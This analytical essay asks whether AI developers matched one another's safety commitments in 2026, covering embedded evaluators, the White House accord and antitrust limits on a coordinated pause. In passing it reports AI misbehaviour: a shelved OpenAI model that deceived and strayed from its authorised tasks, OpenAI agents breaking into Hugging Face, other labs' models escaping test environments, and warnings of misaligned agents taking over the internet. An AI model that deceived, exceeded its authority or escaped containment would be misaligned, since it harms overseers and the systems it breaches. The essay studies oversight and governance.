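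Anthropic's policy has become more conditional. In February 2026 the company dropped its central promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate (Nolan, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, 2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors pressed ahead. The new policy commits the company to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts.

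Anthropic looks like a player who contributes generously at first, sees that the others don't, and cuts back. This may be the best-documented case of a developer adjusting its safety commitments to its rivals' behaviour, in this case by weakening them. But Anthropic also cited a changed political landscape, and any company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has reason to blame its competitors.

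In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or temporarily halt its own work if there were systems for verifying compliance and other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, along with rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

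"We expect that we would" is a forecast rather than a promise, and no single rival could meet these conditions, because they require nearly everyone to stop. If OpenAI alone had stopped training the next day and let anyone inspect its computers, Anthropic could have carried on without contradicting itself. The statement also does not cover the more practical question of what Anthropic would do if one competitor delayed one model by three months.

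In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace this acceleration deliberately. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta AI's chief scientist and Google's head of AI safety and alignment.

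The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing required little sacrifice. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios, so the statement wasn't entirely a staff protest against management. It may still have been useful because each company learned from it that senior people at its rivals worried about the same thing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing, and added that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

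### How safety frameworks spread

Amodei's claim that the other companies "all followed suit" refers to published safety frameworks, in which a developer describes the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The dates only partly support him:

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
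| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | February 2025, as a draft | 17 |

OpenAI followed within months. Meta and xAI took almost a year and a half and published just as a deadline arrived. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they and 14 other companies had promised governments to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI's case is not clear-cut either, because the British government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023.

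Anthropic's example may have influenced its rivals through governments rather than directly. Officials could more easily ask every company for a framework once one company had shown what a framework looked like. But a company that publishes one because it promised a government it would isn't necessarily reciprocating. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, so having one no longer reveals much about a company's willingness to match others.

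### The pledge of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), this access meant offices, access badges and company laptops.

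Unlike the June statement, this commitment did not depend on what anyone else did. Amodei said Anthropic was making it unilaterally, and he called on governments to require other leading companies to match it.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the responses. An hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", although he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path but its details needed working through.

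Only Altman promised to do what Anthropic was doing. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. In the remarks that Berkowitz quotes, Musk and Hassabis support the general direction but do not commit their companies to anything.

METR began its work inside Anthropic in October. In preparation for outside assessments of its own, OpenAI had published on 22 September four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

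### What OpenAI's assessors may see and publish

The terms are unusually well documented because some of the assessors described them publicly. The next table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's descriptions.

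| Assessor | What it will study | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them safe | Six people for four months, with defined limits on access; two public reports |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests; a public report |
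| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards | Records and intermediate versions from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material from the report, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. OpenAI is not paying Transluce for the work.

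Apollo has similar rules on redaction, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rules are stricter for information from employees, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

Several researchers told NPR that this was much less than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. If Apollo is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI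 before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. One of its managers said the access was deep and covered the tools and models most important for judging the company's safety claims.

The critics are right about the pledge, as Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. But he notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under a later White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He worries that the company was replacing a strong commitment with a weaker one.

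It is harder to judge whether OpenAI did less than Anthropic. Anthropic promised continuing access, while OpenAI has agreed to time-limited projects on chosen subjects. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so its evaluators can't publish freely either. OpenAI also brought in four organisations, although Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details aren't settled.

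The most reasonable reading is that OpenAI partly matched Anthropic's step. In laboratory games, too, followers usually give less than the leader. But safety effort has no common unit here, so nobody can say whether OpenAI matched 50% or 80% of the step. Embedded evaluators are also mainly a way of making safety effort visible. A company that lets them in gives up some secrecy and staff time, but much less than it would lose by delaying a profitable model for a long time. Letting them in shows that the company is willing to be watched, but it doesn't show that the company would make larger sacrifices if its rivals did.

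### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the White House accord

The other large developers made their clearest promises of outside scrutiny through the government. On 29 September, Google, Meta, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

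The accord names no penalty for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry for policing itself. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

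The government then added some pressure. In October its new AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December all six companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. These promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

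Google, Meta and SpaceX promised less by signing the accord than Anthropic had promised on 12 September, because an external auditor need not be an embedded evaluator. An auditor could review documents the company supplies and test whether its controls work without having a desk there, talking freely to employees or seeing a training run in progress. The three companies may give their auditors more access than the accord requires.

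### When OpenAI held a model back

A delayed release would be a more demanding test of reciprocity. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

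OpenAI's rivals gave no obvious sign of holding back in return. Anthropic released its new top model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, six weeks after the report. The company may have delayed that release or done extra testing without saying so.

This was not a good test, though. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI had its own reasons to withhold it. Rivals could easily have seen the decision as a response to a technical failure rather than a contribution to everyone's safety. OpenAI also didn't ask anyone to follow, and it had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says more generally that stricter safety requirements are slowing the company's releases. If that continues, rivals will have a better opportunity to respond.

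OpenAI took two other steps that might have been costly. Altman told reporters that the company paused its model training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In September he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic kept preparing for its own share sale.

But postponing a share sale is not itself safety work, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. OpenAI paused training after an accident at the company, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after failed tests there. Its most expensive known steps therefore look more like responses to its own problems than to a rival's restraint.

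### The "race to the top"

Amodei has his own explanation of why companies copy safety practices, which he calls the race to the top. In his November essay, he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

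This differs from conditional cooperation because nobody needs to care about fairness or expect a favour in return. Suppose two companies compete for staff, and letting in evaluators costs a company 10 units. If only one of them does it, recruits worth 12 units move to that company from the other. The payoffs are then:

| | Rival has no evaluators | Rival has evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Company has no evaluators | 0 | −12 |
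| Company has evaluators | 2 | −10 |

Each company does better with evaluators, whatever the other does. But when both have them, neither gains recruits, and each is 10 units worse off than if neither had them. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the companies, though the public benefits when both have evaluators.

In the same example, the race could produce weak imitations. If recruits notice only whether a company has evaluators, a company could offer a limited programme that cost 4 units and keep just as many recruits. Anthropic would then have reason to weaken its programme too. Critics who read the terms closely, as Von Arx and Mowshowitz did, make this less likely if recruits listen to them.

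The race is also limited in what it can achieve. If a safety measure cost 100 units and attracted recruits worth 12, neither company would adopt it for that reason. The mechanism should therefore work better for publishing a policy or hosting evaluators than for slowing development. Amodei acknowledges another difficulty, that being in the lead gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field.

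He bases the theory on his own experience and gives no figures or names. He also has a strong interest in believing it, because he gives it as the reason Anthropic exists. The theory is still plausible. OpenAI quickly and publicly promised to adopt a practice that recruits could see, then offered a narrower version of it, which is what a company competing for staff would do.

### Fairness, favours and persuasion

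A preference for fairness could also explain why OpenAI followed Anthropic. Many people at both companies want the industry to slow down together. But a company that matched others out of fairness would have little reason to restrict the parts of the programme that outsiders rarely notice, such as conversations with employees. Confidentiality and security could explain those restrictions, so they are only weak evidence against this explanation.

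Strategic reciprocity explains the September pledge less well. Anthropic's commitment was unconditional, so OpenAI did not need to match it to keep Anthropic's evaluators in place. OpenAI may still have hoped that matching it would make a later agreement on pacing easier to reach.

A better example of reciprocity is Anthropic's decision to publish its text-prediction curve "in kind" after OpenAI published one. The phrase suggests that Anthropic was returning a favour, and no law required either company to publish. Both companies revealed some information about their progress without sacrificing any of that progress.

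OpenAI's leaders may also have found Amodei's argument convincing. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might take over the internet. A rival convinced by this would act on it even if Anthropic later changed its mind. But the other chief executives already had much of the same information, so they probably learned more from the essay about Anthropic's intentions than about the danger.

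### Accidents and politics as common causes

These explanations all assume that one company's action influenced another, but the companies might instead have been reacting to the same events. The Hugging Face break-in is the strongest candidate for such an event. Amodei cites it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and argues that every leading company should act as though it had itself caused the incident. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments.

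The incident also gave developers a reason to use embedded evaluators in particular. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A developer that accepted this argument would want evaluators inside the company during training. Two developers could have reached that conclusion independently, and OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, had the most need to reassure people.

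The companies also faced political pressure. The pledges came 52 days before the midterm elections. Members of Congress were urging the House Speaker to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. An Anthropic researcher had also just resigned and issued a dire public warning about AI.

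If the threat of regulation was the main cause, the companies were contributing to a different public good from the one they described. Every developer benefits if Congress doesn't regulate the industry, and each might hope that the others' promises will be enough to prevent that. Sacks suspected another political motive. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements would look like an attempt to use regulation to their own advantage.

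### What competition law allows

Companies might want to match one another's restraint but fear that agreeing to do so would break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering justifications. Felstead explains that agreements between competitors to limit output are the standard example, and an agreement to stop developing and releasing AI models could look very much like one.

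The risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause:

| Arrangement | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Companies formally agree to pause together | High, because a court could treat it as a limit on output |

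Courts might not accept safety as a defence. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a carefully monitored AI pause, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

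The features that would help conditional cooperators trust one another therefore also create legal risk. An agreement is easier to prove if it includes a firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, verification and consequences for breaking it. The White House accord does not legally require developers to stop at a specified danger level. A law that required every developer to do so would largely remove this risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

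Competition law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, and Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. An evaluator's presence also doesn't limit what a company may sell. So the law may help explain why companies have matched one another on transparency but not on pace, although the pattern would probably be the same without it, because a company loses much more by slowing down than by being transparent.

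The law also makes the record harder to interpret. If two chief executives wanted to make a reciprocal deal, their lawyers would probably advise them to announce separate decisions. An outsider would then see two unilateral commitments and couldn't tell whether either depended on the other.

### What the timing can distinguish

Amodei's essay almost certainly affected the form of OpenAI's promise. Altman responded within two and a half hours and promised the same new arrangement, embedded evaluators, in nearly the same words. An accident or an election might lead two companies to promise more safety work in the same month, but it would be very unlikely to produce such similar promises on the same morning.

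It is much less clear that the essay made OpenAI more willing to spend money on safety. Altman's interview about postponing the share sale took place on the Friday, the day before Amodei published the essay, and OpenAI had already paused training after the break-in. Without the essay, OpenAI might have announced a different measure of similar cost that autumn.

The accord alone did not start OpenAI's programme, since OpenAI published its principles for assessors a week before the companies signed, though it may have known the accord was coming. The agreements with assessors came 65 days after Altman's pledge and 48 days after the accord, so either could have led to them. Anthropic's example may also have influenced the accord, since the companies agreed to outside evaluation only 17 days after Amodei called for it.

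Later events could better distinguish these explanations. The accord requires an auditor but not employee-like access. If OpenAI gives its assessors much broader access in 2027, the accord alone will not explain it, and Altman's pledge or competition with Anthropic will become a more likely reason. If Anthropic restricted METR's access and OpenAI then restricted its own assessors' access, with no new law or accident to explain both decisions, that would be stronger evidence of matching than anything so far. The hiring of auditors by 31 December, which all six companies have promised, will reveal less because the companies accepted the same deadline from the same task force.
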